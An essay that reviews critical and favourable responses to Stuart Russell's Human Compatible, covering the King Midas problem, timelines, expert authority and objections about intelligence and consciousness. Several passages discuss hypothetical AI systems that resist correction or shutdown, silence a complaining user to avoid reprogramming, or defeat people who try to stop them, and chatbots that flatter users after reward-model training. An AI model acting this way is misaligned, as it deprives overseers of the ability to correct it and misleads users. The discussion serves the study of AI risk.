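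### Midas turned against Russell

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that Russell's own proposal could run into the King Midas problem. Russell wants a machine to serve preferences that it can't observe directly and has to infer. The blog points out that researchers know two ways to give a machine an objective, by showing it many examples of correct results or by rewarding it according to something easy to measure. Neither suits an objective such as "whatever people turn out to prefer," which a machine can't interpret until it has learned what people and preferences are.

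The blogger uses King Midas to show what can go wrong when a machine predicts what people prefer and then uses the prediction as its objective. In the example, a naive new AI predicts that Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. If that prediction becomes the objective, the machine will resist learning that the king regrets the gift, because learning might interfere with making gold.

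A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two designs differ. Suppose the machine assigns a 95% probability to the golden touch being worth +10 to the king and a 5% probability to its being worth −100. The gift's expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, so the machine grants it. The king then tries to eat, and cries out. If a miserable king would cry out 99% of the time and a contented one 1% of the time, the probability that he is miserable rises from 5% to about 84%, and the expected value of letting him keep the gift falls to about −82.

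When the king cries out, a machine built as Russell intends takes the gift back, because it is still trying to satisfy his real preferences. A machine that adopted its first prediction as its objective goes on valuing the gift at +4.5 whatever he does. His cry gives it no information about how to score higher, and if his complaints might lead someone to reprogram it, it has a reason to silence him.

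Russell's machine would also have had a good reason to ask the king first. If he can say truthfully whether he would like golden food, asking him has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = +9.5, more than twice that of going ahead. So the objection casts doubt on whether anyone can build a machine that follows Russell's principle, not on the principle itself. The blogger accepts this and finds Russell "fairly convincing" that machines designed by his rules would be relatively safe. But the blogger doubts that such machines can be built, and gives the rules only a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution to the risks of AI.

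One of the blogger's suggestions is to start the machine on an easier objective and switch it to Russell's once it understands what humans and preferences are. But by the off-switch argument, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from replacing that objective, because it would then do worse by it. The engineers would have to make the change while the machine was still too weak to stop them.

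Part of the problem has become easier since 2020, because language models learn a great deal about people from text before anyone trains them towards a goal. But developers have often trained a second model to predict which answers people will like, and then trained the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. This is close to the shortcut the blogger warned about, and one result was chatbots that flatter their users. The developers could retrain them, so this was a mild, reversible form of Midas's mistake.

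Alexander raises a related problem that affects even a correctly built machine. He retells an example in which a robot gets excellent information that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, but she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot initially gave that possibility a probability of zero, no evidence could persuade it, because a probability updated from zero stays at zero. Similarly, a machine that had ruled out the possibility that a king wants gold but not golden food would have to find another explanation for his cry.

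Russell's answer is to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small. Alexander objects that a robot that took every possibility seriously might learn only that this woman values paperclips at 80 cents at 12:08 a.m. on January 14, when she is standing in her bedroom. His worry is too strong if the robot starts by giving simpler possibilities more weight, as statisticians often do, because it can then generalise and still correct itself when it gets contrary evidence. But somebody has to choose those weights, and a bad choice could leave the robot acting on the wrong preferences for a long time. Alexander reports that Russell admits there is "no working example" of a machine that handles this, but assures readers that current thinking about machine learning covers the general idea, an assurance Alexander finds "half-meaningless and half-reassuring."

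### Why so few reviewers used them

The reviewers don't explain their choice of examples, so any account of the pattern is inference. Lack of space is the simplest explanation, but it can't explain the whole pattern. It may account for some of the omissions, since Kirkus Reviews had a few hundred words and Poole had to fit two books into one review. However, Slate Star Codex had more room than anyone and named neither problem, while Thornhill mentioned Midas in a short column.

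Bostrom's earlier success probably matters more. Poole credits *Superintelligence* with popularising the modern version of the problem and calls the paperclips "notorious," which suggests he expected many readers to know them already. He was also reviewing Chivers's book about the Rationalists, who used the story as a standard example. A reviewer who already has a well-known illustration of a danger has less need of a new one. HAL is similarly familiar, so AI and Faith's reviewer could bring in the whole film with the word "remember."

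Reviewers may have dropped Midas, even though he is better known than the paperclips, because of how people use his name. In everyday English, and especially on the business pages, someone with the Midas touch is good at making money, so a writer would first have to explain that Russell means something else.

*Human Compatible* also gives reviewers many other examples to use. Thornhill chose the cat, Sample the coffee, and Leslie, in *Nature*, the machine that removes acid from the oceans. Alexander noticed that Russell's usual stand-in for a superintelligent system is Robbie, a household robot who shops and books appointments for a woman named Harriet. He thought this ordinariness let Russell discuss superintelligence without sounding weird. A reviewer who wanted to reassure readers that the book was sensible would naturally prefer a household example to the gorilla problem.

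The gorilla problem is also limited because it shows what losing control would be like without showing how it would happen. Russell made this point himself in 2017, when he said that the queasy feeling it produces leads nowhere. Reviewers with room for one illustration mostly wanted to explain what a machine might do wrong, and the paperclips, the coffee and the cat were more useful for that.

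## Which reviewers accepted the existential-risk argument, and on what grounds?

A reviewer who praises *Human Compatible* may be agreeing with any of four claims: that the danger from superintelligent machines is a respectable subject, that Russell is right that machines built on the standard model could end human control or human life, that the danger is near enough to act on now, and that his remedy would work. A reviewer may accept one of these claims and still doubt the next.

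The table shows where seven favourable reviewers and columnists stand on each claim. A dash means the writer takes no position on that claim in the freely available text.

| Reviewer | Is the subject respectable? | Is the argument sound? | Is it near enough to act on? | Would the remedy work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, *Guardian* | Yes | Yes, "convincing" | Repeats the estimate of about 80 years | Doubts that it is finished |
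| Poole, *Spectator* | Yes, in Russell's hands | Largely, and calls it rigorous | Gives about 80 years and asks for nothing in particular | "Sounds like a start" |
| Naughton, *Literary Review* | Yes, the biggest question about AI | – | A question "facing us today" | – |
| Thornhill, *Financial Times* | Yes | Names extinction, but mostly reports Russell's view | Yes, people should start thinking now | Doubts that anyone can settle whose preferences count |
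| Waters, *Financial Times* | Yes | Praises its rigour | – | – |
| Kirkus Reviews | Yes | Yes, as a case for planning | Yes, while there is still time | Reports Russell's optimism |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes, without reservation | Yes | "Not a perfect recipe" |

All seven accept that the subject is respectable, but none endorses Russell's remedy outright. The two *Financial Times* pieces are less committed than their praise for Russell suggests. Waters admires the book's "bracing intellectual rigour," but that doesn't show he accepts its premises. Curio, the audio service that recorded his review, advertises the book as "a brighter prediction of our future alongside AI." The wording is Curio's own, and it fits Russell's confidence in his remedy better than his warning about losing control.

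Naughton defends the subject as respectable by saying that superintelligence is one of four existential risks that the astronomer Martin Rees and his colleagues study at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This is good evidence that serious academics think the question deserves their time, but weak evidence that the danger is likely, because such a centre exists partly to study unlikely disasters.

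The subject was already fairly respectable before Russell's book. Kirkus quotes him on "the implications of introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth," but the phrase comes from *The Economist*'s 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Russell explains in the article based on his sixth chapter. The *Economist* review said those implications deserved "hard thinking," which is about as far as Kirkus and Naughton went five years later.

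The Next Web's reviewer goes furthest in accepting the argument. In the review, which first appeared on TechTalks, the reviewer discusses recommendation systems that pursue clicks and purchases regardless of the harm they do. The reviewer expects the harm to grow as the algorithms improve, and concludes that a superintelligent system fixed on one goal "will eventually sacrifice the entire human race." Russell is more careful, and writes that success in AI's current form "could well be catastrophic."

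People would presumably shut down a recommendation system that did more and more harm long before it threatened anyone's survival. Russell answers that a capable machine would have a reason to stop them, but the reviewer also omits this off-switch argument. Poole and Sample both include it, so although they are calmer, they give readers more reason to believe in extinction than this reviewer, who is the surest of it.

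### The man who wrote the textbook

Most of the favourable reviewers mention Russell's textbook, and some rely heavily on it. The Next Web starts by dismissing two more famous people who gave similar warnings, saying that Stephen Hawking was a physicist, not a computer scientist, and that Elon Musk "is, well, Elon." But it says Russell "certainly knows what he's talking about." Kirkus calls his textbook widely used and his new book authoritative. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing about.

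Poole relies on authority differently, by contrasting Russell with the Rationalists in Tom Chivers's book. He wonders whether they are a millenarian movement or even, as one sceptic told Chivers, a "sex cult." He then introduces Russell with the words "Not among the cultists," and the review becomes much more respectful.

However, the distinction between Russell and the cultists depends more on who they are than on what they argue. Poole explains Russell's case with the paperclip example, which the Rationalists had been using for years. Russell also quotes Alexander, one of the best-known Rationalist bloggers, and says he "summed it up brilliantly." A reader who found the argument silly from the Rationalists but sensible from Russell would be judging the speaker.

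Deferring to Russell's authority isn't entirely unreasonable, because someone who has taught the subject to much of the world is unlikely to have made an elementary mistake about how AI systems work, and few readers could spot such a mistake themselves. His authority is a good reason to read him before dismissing him, but it counts for less in predicting how a machine that nobody has built would behave. A commenter under the TechTalks review said so rudely, pointing out that Russell admits nobody knows how to make a machine really intelligent and concluding that he is in the wrong field. This is unfair, because the argument mainly concerns machines that choose actions to achieve an objective, which are what Russell's field studies. But the commenter is right that nobody is an expert on superintelligence in the way that Russell is an expert on search algorithms.

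Anyone who accepted the argument purely because an expert made it would also have to consider that many other experts disagreed. Thornhill, in the column that the NZ Herald reprinted, calls Russell "something of an outlier in the AI community" for sounding such alarms, which suggests that most experts were on the other side. Thornhill softens the point by mentioning Russell's complaint about "denialism" in the industry. In his own article, Russell suspects his colleagues of tribalism, meaning that they hear any talk of risk as an attack on their field. He may be right, but explaining why people resist a conclusion doesn't show that it is true.

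Thornhill wrote that Russell was an outlier "for the moment," and was wise to add the qualification. Russell told NDTV in September 2026 (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*) that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of enormous risk to humanity. A reviewer could no longer treat the warning as one professor's eccentricity. Still, the signatures don't show how likely the danger is, or whether Russell's reasons or different ones persuaded the signatories.

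Russell appeals to authority for a narrower purpose than his reviewers do. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had suggested that fear of AI came from ignorance, and had accused Hawking and Musk of Luddism. Russell replied that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified to discuss AI. This is a fair reply to a charge of ignorance, and Russell doesn't use it to support any further claim.

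### Two asteroids

Poole's other reason for taking the danger seriously is the size of the possible loss. He writes that even if the Rationalists are a cult, people might need to take them seriously, just as they should the possibility of a big asteroid hitting the Earth. It might be unlikely, "but the downside is an extinction-level event." He says this before he introduces Russell, and it is the most he offers in the Rationalists' favour.

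The reasoning is like that of someone buying insurance, who multiplies the chance of a disaster by the loss it would cause. Suppose an asteroid large enough to kill everyone arrives once in 100 million years. The chance of one in the next 80 years is then slightly less than one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 6,400 lives, which easily justifies paying some astronomers to look for asteroids. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone over the same 80 years, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, or 8,000 if the chance were one in a million.

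Those two figures for AI differ by a factor of 10,000, and the strength of the case for worrying depends on which is closer to the truth. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact by counting craters and tracking objects in space. There is no record of earlier superintelligences, so the probability has to come from arguments like Russell's. Poole's comparison explains why even a small probability would matter, but that reasoning would apply equally to any imagined scenario in which everyone dies. It doesn't show that the probability for AI is as high as 1%, or even above one in a million.

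Russell's asteroid example is different because astronomers already know the asteroid will arrive in 2069, so there is no small probability to multiply. His point is how long the preparations might take. He uses the example to answer Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the asteroid comparison in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that with a real asteroid, people would know what was coming and roughly what it would do, whereas Russell warns only that some sort of thing will interact with humanity in some way, at an unknown date. Hanson likened this to hearing about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons in 1500, when the sensible course would have been to gather general resources and wait until people knew more.

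Hanson is right that the asteroid comparison makes the problem look better defined than it is, but his own comparison makes it look less defined than it is. In 1500 nobody knew any nuclear physics, so nobody could have done useful work on nuclear safety. By 2019 researchers had built many machines that pursued the wrong objective, and Russell's group had already proved theorems about when a robot should accept being switched off. It is uncertain whether results about such small models will apply to a superintelligent machine, but researchers clearly had something to work on.

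### Betting against inventors

Poole also argues that it has "always been a bad bet" to call a scientific or technological revolution impossible, citing flying machines as an example. Alexander makes a half-joking version of the same point with science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law, under which a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

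"Always" is too strong, since people who bet against perpetual-motion machines or against turning lead into gold with chemistry have won every time. People remember flying machines because they succeeded, and forget most of the inventions that never worked, along with those who correctly dismissed them. Forecasters who promised thinking machines have a poor record too, as Poole knows. He opens his review by observing that the world is in its second or third AI "hype-bubble" since the 1960s, and that companies had secretly hired thousands of people to check what users said to their supposedly intelligent assistants.

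Russell has a better reason to think superhuman machines are possible. A report on AI's future from a group called AI100 had claimed that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell asked what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain." The brain is an arrangement of atoms, and it evolved under limits on size and energy supply that don't have to apply to a machine. Birds gave early aviators a similar reason for hope, so the flying machine is a better example than Poole's general rule about bad bets.

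Neither the rule nor the brain is evidence of when such a machine will arrive or whether it would be dangerous. A reviewer who is persuaded that superintelligence is possible has one less objection to Russell's argument, but still needs reasons to accept the rest of it.

### What reviewers did with the 80 years

Reviewers used the book's estimate of when real AI might arrive in different ways. Poole reports that Russell "guesses" it might come in around 80 years, and Sample repeats the figure. In his Church Times review, *AI and forgetting being human*, Mark Vernon writes that machines more intelligent than people should worry us even if they are "not likely to happen this century." Eighty years from 2019 is 2099, so Vernon places their arrival slightly later than Russell does.

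Poole omits that Russell, in the same passage, calls his timeline of 80 years "considerably more conservative than that of the typical AI researcher," as quoted by Overcoming Bias. Russell meant that he expected superintelligence later than most of his colleagues did. Without that remark, a reader of the *Spectator* would naturally assume that Russell's estimate was among the shortest in the field.

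The Next Web's reviewer gives the same false impression more directly, claiming that "virtually all of the field's who's who" put human-level AI at least half a century away. This presents an uncertain forecast as a guaranteed minimum. It is also hard to reconcile with a passage the reviewer quotes later, in which Russell says that superhuman AI, like nuclear fission, might arrive considerably sooner than expected. Russell was fairly confident of some breathing space because he thought several major breakthroughs were still missing. If only one were missing, he wrote, superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly.

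Even if the 80-year estimate is right, it doesn't show that there is plenty of time. If the machines arrive in 2099 and making them safe takes 20 years, researchers can wait until 2079. If it takes 50 years, they must start by 2049, and if it takes 90, they should have started in 2009. If the machines arrive in 40 years instead of 80, each of these dates moves 40 years earlier, so even the 50-year solution is already late. Nobody knows when the machines will arrive or how long making them safe will take, so the estimate is a weaker reason to wait than it seems.

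Kirkus concludes that Russell has made a strong case for planning for the day when machines can outsmart people. It reports his view that the world's leading AI experts would fail if they tried to build a human-level system immediately, even with unlimited resources, and takes this as a sign that there is "still time to change course."

Planning is easy to agree to because it takes little effort and commits nobody to much. Russell encouraged this agreement by quoting Alexander's joke that believers and sceptics both want a couple of bright people to start on the early stages of the problem, without panic or a ban on research. Hanson objected that Russell was asking for much more, because replacing the standard model would require AI and related fields to stop optimising simple fixed objectives and instead build systems that try to work out everybody's preferences about everything. He thought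 Russell's case was not nearly strong enough to justify such a large and expensive change.

This is a fair description of what Russell wants, since he says the standard model "must be replaced." Kirkus and The Next Web both make the scale of the proposal clear by quoting his call for a "radically new direction," but neither asked what it would take to carry out. A reviewer could agree that somebody should plan without agreeing that a whole industry should rebuild its methods, and one who had considered what rebuilding would take might have wanted stronger proof of the danger.

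The Next Web repeats Russell's argument that if the risks of AI are not dealt with, there will be no benefits either. His example is nuclear power. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate just before Chernobyl. Thornhill also mentions Chernobyl, reporting Russell's fear that it may take a tragedy on that scale to make people see the importance of control. Such a disaster would help as a warning only if the machine that caused it were too weak to stop people from responding, so nobody can rely on getting such a warning in time.

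### Doubts about the remedy, and a slower danger

Poole describes Russell's solution as a kind of "epistemic humility," in which the machine has no goals and infers what to do by watching what people prefer. Strictly, it has one goal, to satisfy those preferences. Poole notes that some people have evil preferences, but he thinks the idea sounds like a start and doesn't pursue the problem. The Next Web's reviewer says that a machine of Russell's kind "would never spin out of control," which Russell hasn't proved, but then lists the problems of conflicting preferences and malicious owners.

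Thornhill is more critical of the remedy. Besides asking whose preferences should count, he raises the problem of wireheading, the artificial stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Laboratory rats will press a lever for this repeatedly, and he expects that people in the wrong conditions would do the same until they died. This is a serious problem for a machine that learns what people want from what they do, because it might take lever-pressing as evidence of a preference and supply more levers. Thornhill adds that democratic governments and markets are also supposed to serve people's preferences, which suggests that computer scientists face a very old problem as well as a new one. He wants philosophers and economists to help, and says that AI is too important to leave to computer scientists alone.

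Sample is the most enthusiastic newspaper reviewer, so his reservations matter most. He finds Russell's case convincing but doubts that the remedy is finished. He ends by saying that the danger the book conveys is less sudden destruction than enfeeblement, the slow loss of human skill and autonomy.

This is a retreat from existential risk only for readers who equate the term with extinction. It also covers a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, even if everyone survives in comfort. Russell later described enfeeblement in these terms in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, where he said that people could lose control quickly, to machines that identified them as a threat, or slowly, by handing over the work of offices, universities and governments. As people did less of the thinking, their abilities would decline and they would depend on the machines even more.

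But enfeeblement, the danger Sample describes, doesn't follow from the argument he calls convincing. A machine with a correctly stated objective that let people switch it off could still cause it by being so useful that nobody bothered to learn anything difficult. Russell's remedy would make machines better at giving people what they want, so it could make this danger worse unless the machines also understood that people want to remain capable.

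## What did the critical reviewers object to, and do the objections hold?

Four reviewers criticised both Russell's argument and how he presented it. Kanta Dihal, in *Physics Today*, thought that superintelligence already gets too much attention. David Leslie, in *Nature*, doubted that the machines Russell fears deserve to be called intelligent. James McConnachie, in the *Times*, and Mark Vernon, in the *Church Times*, thought Russell had left out what matters most about minds and human life.

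### Too much attention to superintelligence

Dihal enjoyed Russell's writing, and it reminded her of her "main contention," that too many people write about superintelligence instead of "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice." Algorithmic injustice means unfair decisions by software, such as wrongly refusing loans to people from one neighbourhood. She agrees that "a few brilliant people" should think about superintelligence, but stresses "a few."

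Dihal's objection is about how to divide effort, so it could be right even if Russell's warning is sound. Researchers have limited time, and if enough of them already study a distant danger, the next one may do more good by working on a present harm. Dihal gives the example of driverless cars, which rely on power-hungry servers and threaten the climate, people's safety and their privacy.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a broader version of this objection, which it calls the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, today's AI is dangerous because people believe the hype about it, make bad decisions with it or give it bad instructions, and these problems could gradually grow into a disaster without any superintelligence. One example is Russell's King Midas problem, in which a system does what people told it to do when they should have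 told it something else. Research on wrongly stated objectives could therefore help with both present and future harms, but it would do little about an employer who knowingly uses a discriminatory hiring program.

Dihal defends her priorities by writing that achieving superintelligence within our children's lifetime "poses a significantly lower risk" than the possibility that those children will be rubbing sticks together for fire, having survived catastrophic global warming or a world war. She compares only how likely the two are, and gives no probability for either. Anyone choosing between two dangers also needs to know how bad each would be and how much extra work could reduce it.

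Russell had also compared some of these dangers, but he ranked events by their consequences and Dihal ranked them by likelihood, so both rankings could be correct. In the book, Russell describes a 2013 talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London in which he offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future. They included everybody dying, perhaps in a climate catastrophe, and the invention of superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes.

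Dihal could still be right once severity is counted. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a collapse that kills nine-tenths of the world's eight billion people, and a 1% chance that superintelligent machines kill everyone. The expected loss is 720 million lives from the collapse and 80 million from the machines, so on these invented figures the collapse is still the more urgent problem. The ranking could change for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction is permanent, while the survivors in Dihal's example might eventually rebuild. A permanent loss of control would also affect every later generation.

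The comparison is also weak because it leaves out algorithmic injustice. If global warming and world war deserve more attention than superintelligence because they are more likely, that is a reason to work on those two problems. Dihal would need a separate argument for moving people to the study of biased software, which is already doing harm but is much less destructive than either.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises people who dismiss a danger because it seems unlikely. His main target is a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from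 an AI that could threaten our species.

That figure is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent of a single flight. Price's rule also has the same weakness as Poole's asteroid comparison, since both could apply to any imagined disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but answers that people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny," and that some of those giving the warnings are leading experts, including Russell.

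Price's rule counts against Dihal's comparison but not her conclusion. She doesn't want to ignore superintelligence, and his rule doesn't determine how many people should study it. Price also wants researchers to deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

But as Hanson pointed out, replacing the standard model would require most of the field to change its methods, not just a few people. In his article based on the book, Russell complains that the people building AI give too little thought to what happens if they succeed, and he compares current research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Most of the effort he wants to redirect belongs to these researchers, and Dihal's choice between two groups of critics leaves them out.

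### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Dihal's objection is more serious if attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared her concern. One said that the "wonderful stories" in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. This plausibly explains how people could become distracted, but interviews can't establish whether they do.

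In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated various outcomes. In February they judged what AI was capable of causing. In May they judged how likely the outcomes were within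 ten years and how large their impact would be, and in June they answered all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability, corrected for the number of comparisons, of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
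|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
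| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the May experiment, where people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have less impact. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not reliably make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

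This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. It is weaker evidence about Dihal's complaint, which concerns what experts write about and study. Survey respondents can give both dangers the highest rating, whereas a foundation that funds one project has less money for others. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more cautious claim than in the title of her own article, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

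Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally for impact. The similar impact ratings are strange, since existential harms include human extinction. One possible reason is that the scale stops at ten, so a person who gives mass unemployment a nine can rate extinction only one point higher. In any case, a survey like this can't measure how much worse people think extinction would be.

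Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, Dihal has less reason to fear that superintelligence will distract the public from present harms, but another reason to want good writers to spend their time on something other than extinction.

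### Would an intelligent machine suffocate people?

Dihal quotes Russell's definition of a beneficial machine as if it were his definition of intelligence, and calls it "a confusing utilitarian view." If Russell had defined intelligence this way, his argument would fail. Machines would be intelligent to the extent that they achieved human objectives, so a more intelligent machine would always serve people better, and nobody would need to worry about controlling it.

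In his objection in *Nature*, Leslie also connects intelligence with good sense, but he does so deliberately. According to the encyclopedia article about the book, he wrote that Russell "fails to convince" readers that a "second intelligent species" will ever arrive. The article also reports that he "struggles to identify any intelligence" in Russell's example of a machine that removes acid from the oceans by a method that asphyxiates humanity.

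The objection is easy to understand. Anyone who asks for healthier oceans obviously also wants to keep breathing, and an employee who didn't realise this would seem very stupid. Understanding a request usually involves understanding why someone made it, and a machine that couldn't do this might not be clever enough to defeat humanity.

Mitchell (2019) makes the same objection in her *New York Times* essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She argues that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment, which would temper a machine's pursuit of its objectives. She believes human intelligence can't be separated from its apparent shortcomings, but adds, "I can't prove it."

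Russell replies that competence and good aims are separate. He credits the point to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and notes that engineers using the standard model take it for granted. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns which actions earn it a reward, and the same algorithm works whatever the engineers choose to reward, such as making paperclips or calculating more digits of pi.

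As in Russell's reply to Brooks, the ocean machine doesn't have to misunderstand anyone. It could use its knowledge that people want to breathe to predict who will try to stop it. Similarly, a successful con artist needs excellent social judgment and knows what the victim cares about, but doesn't care about the same things.

Knowing the purpose behind a reward doesn't make someone adopt that purpose, as another example from Russell's chapter on intelligence shows. Evolution gave people a reward system that makes them seek sweet food and sex, which generally helped their ancestors pass on their genes. People can understand this and still take drugs or play video games for eighteen hours a day. A biologist who knows why sex is enjoyable may use contraception without feeling she has misunderstood anything.

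*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a different lesson from evolution, arguing that knowledge and values developed together in living things because both help an organism to survive and grow. What an animal learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden." This is a serious challenge to the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But these values are the organism's own and may not include the welfare of others, just as a tiger's values don't include the welfare of deer. Russell needs only the weaker claim that great ability can go with some goals that are disastrous for people.

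The philosophers Müller and Cannon put a concern like Leslie's more precisely in 2021. They argued that the usual case for existential risk doesn't establish its conclusion because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent machines could escape human control refers to general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to an end.

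A reply to them, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), argues that instrumental intelligence is sufficient for both parts of the case. This seems right as long as the skill is broad enough. A chess program is very good at finding means to an end, but only in chess. The ocean machine would have to be good at chemistry, logistics, persuasion and predicting what people will do to carry out its plan against opposition. These are all instrumental skills, and none requires goodwill. If Leslie would rather not call such a machine intelligent, Russell can call it competent without weakening his argument, since its plan would still suffocate everyone.

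Hume doesn't help with the separate question of whether anyone can build a machine with such broad competence. The gorilla problem relies on the example of humans, who gained their power through a mixture of reasoning, language, emotion and cooperation. Mitchell may be right that those abilities are hard to separate, and the human example can't show that a machine could have the useful ones without the rest. So Leslie can reasonably say that Russell hasn't proved a second intelligent species will arrive. Russell doesn't claim to have proved it. He writes that he is "not saying that success in AI will necessarily happen," and asks what would follow if it did.

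### Does a dangerous machine have to be conscious?

McConnachie complains that Russell sidesteps consciousness. In the excerpt on Book Marks, he suggests that an unconscious machine might "merely mimic or obey human purposefulness." The objection has some merit. A chess program doesn't care whether it wins, because nothing matters to it. If having a real purpose means that something matters to you, an unconscious machine has no purposes of its own and is hard to think of as a rival to humanity.

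Russell supports his claim that no behaviour requires consciousness with a thought experiment. Someone gives you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You study the code and find that the program will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the program will also be conscious doesn't change your prediction, because you based it on the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters."

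He also describes a much simpler case of behaviour that looks purposeful. The bacterium *E. coli* swims for longer when it senses rising glucose and tumbles more when it senses falling glucose. This tends to bring it to food, although it has no brain. A philosopher may deny that the bacterium really wants glucose, but it still eats it. In the same way, a machine that only mimicked the purpose of clearing the oceans of acid could still use up the air.

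The thought experiment is limited because it starts with a program that can already destroy humanity. Russell shows that learning whether the program is conscious wouldn't change the prediction, but he leaves open whether anybody could write such a program without making it conscious. Perhaps planning on that scale always brings consciousness with it. Even then, a conscious machine with the wrong objective would be as dangerous as an unconscious one, and McConnachie gives no reason to think that consciousness would improve its objective.

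Consciousness matters more to how people should treat machines. Russell justified his silence on it partly by saying that nobody in AI was trying to make machines conscious or would know where to start. That reason is less satisfactory now. *AI and Consciousness* describes a substantial probability of conscious AI in the near term as "a mainstream view among leading experts," though it accepts that those experts could be wrong. If a machine could suffer, people would have to ask whether they may build it to serve only human preferences, and whether switching it off would harm it. McConnachie's objection would have been stronger if he had asked how Russell's remedy might affect the machines.

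### What people might forget

Vernon accepts that machines could outsmart people without being conscious. His "real fear" is that people who depend on machines will "forget what it means to be human." He objects that the science behind AI reduces intelligence to decision-making. He thinks it leaves out the imaginative intelligence of Jane Austen, Freud and Bach, and the spiritual intelligence behind the visions of Dante and the medieval abbess Hildegard of Bingen. He thinks this kind of intelligence comes from taking part in life with an awake consciousness.

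Vernon's objection doesn't work as a criticism of Russell's warning. A machine could gain power over people without appreciating Bach, so it makes sense to define intelligence by successful action when the question is who will be in control. Russell also doesn't dismiss the qualities that Vernon admires. He writes that wisdom, wit, imagination and creativity may or may not turn out to be essential for making an agent intelligent.

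Vernon's complaint has more force against Russell's remedy, in which machines learn people's preferences from their behavior. Suppose people with endlessly entertaining machines gradually stop reading Dante, and their grandchildren never start. A machine that observes the grandchildren will correctly conclude that they don't want to read Dante, and will give them something else. It will have served them exactly as Russell intended, without deceiving anyone, and no one alive will miss reading Dante.

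Russell gives a good example of this himself. The pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives on a small island off the coast of Panama, appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in the mangrove leaves it eats, and may be going extinct. Russell uses the sloths to show that a whole species can satisfy its reward system in a way that threatens its survival. As with Thornhill's lever-pressers, a machine that judged only by the sloths' behaviour would bring them more of the leaves.

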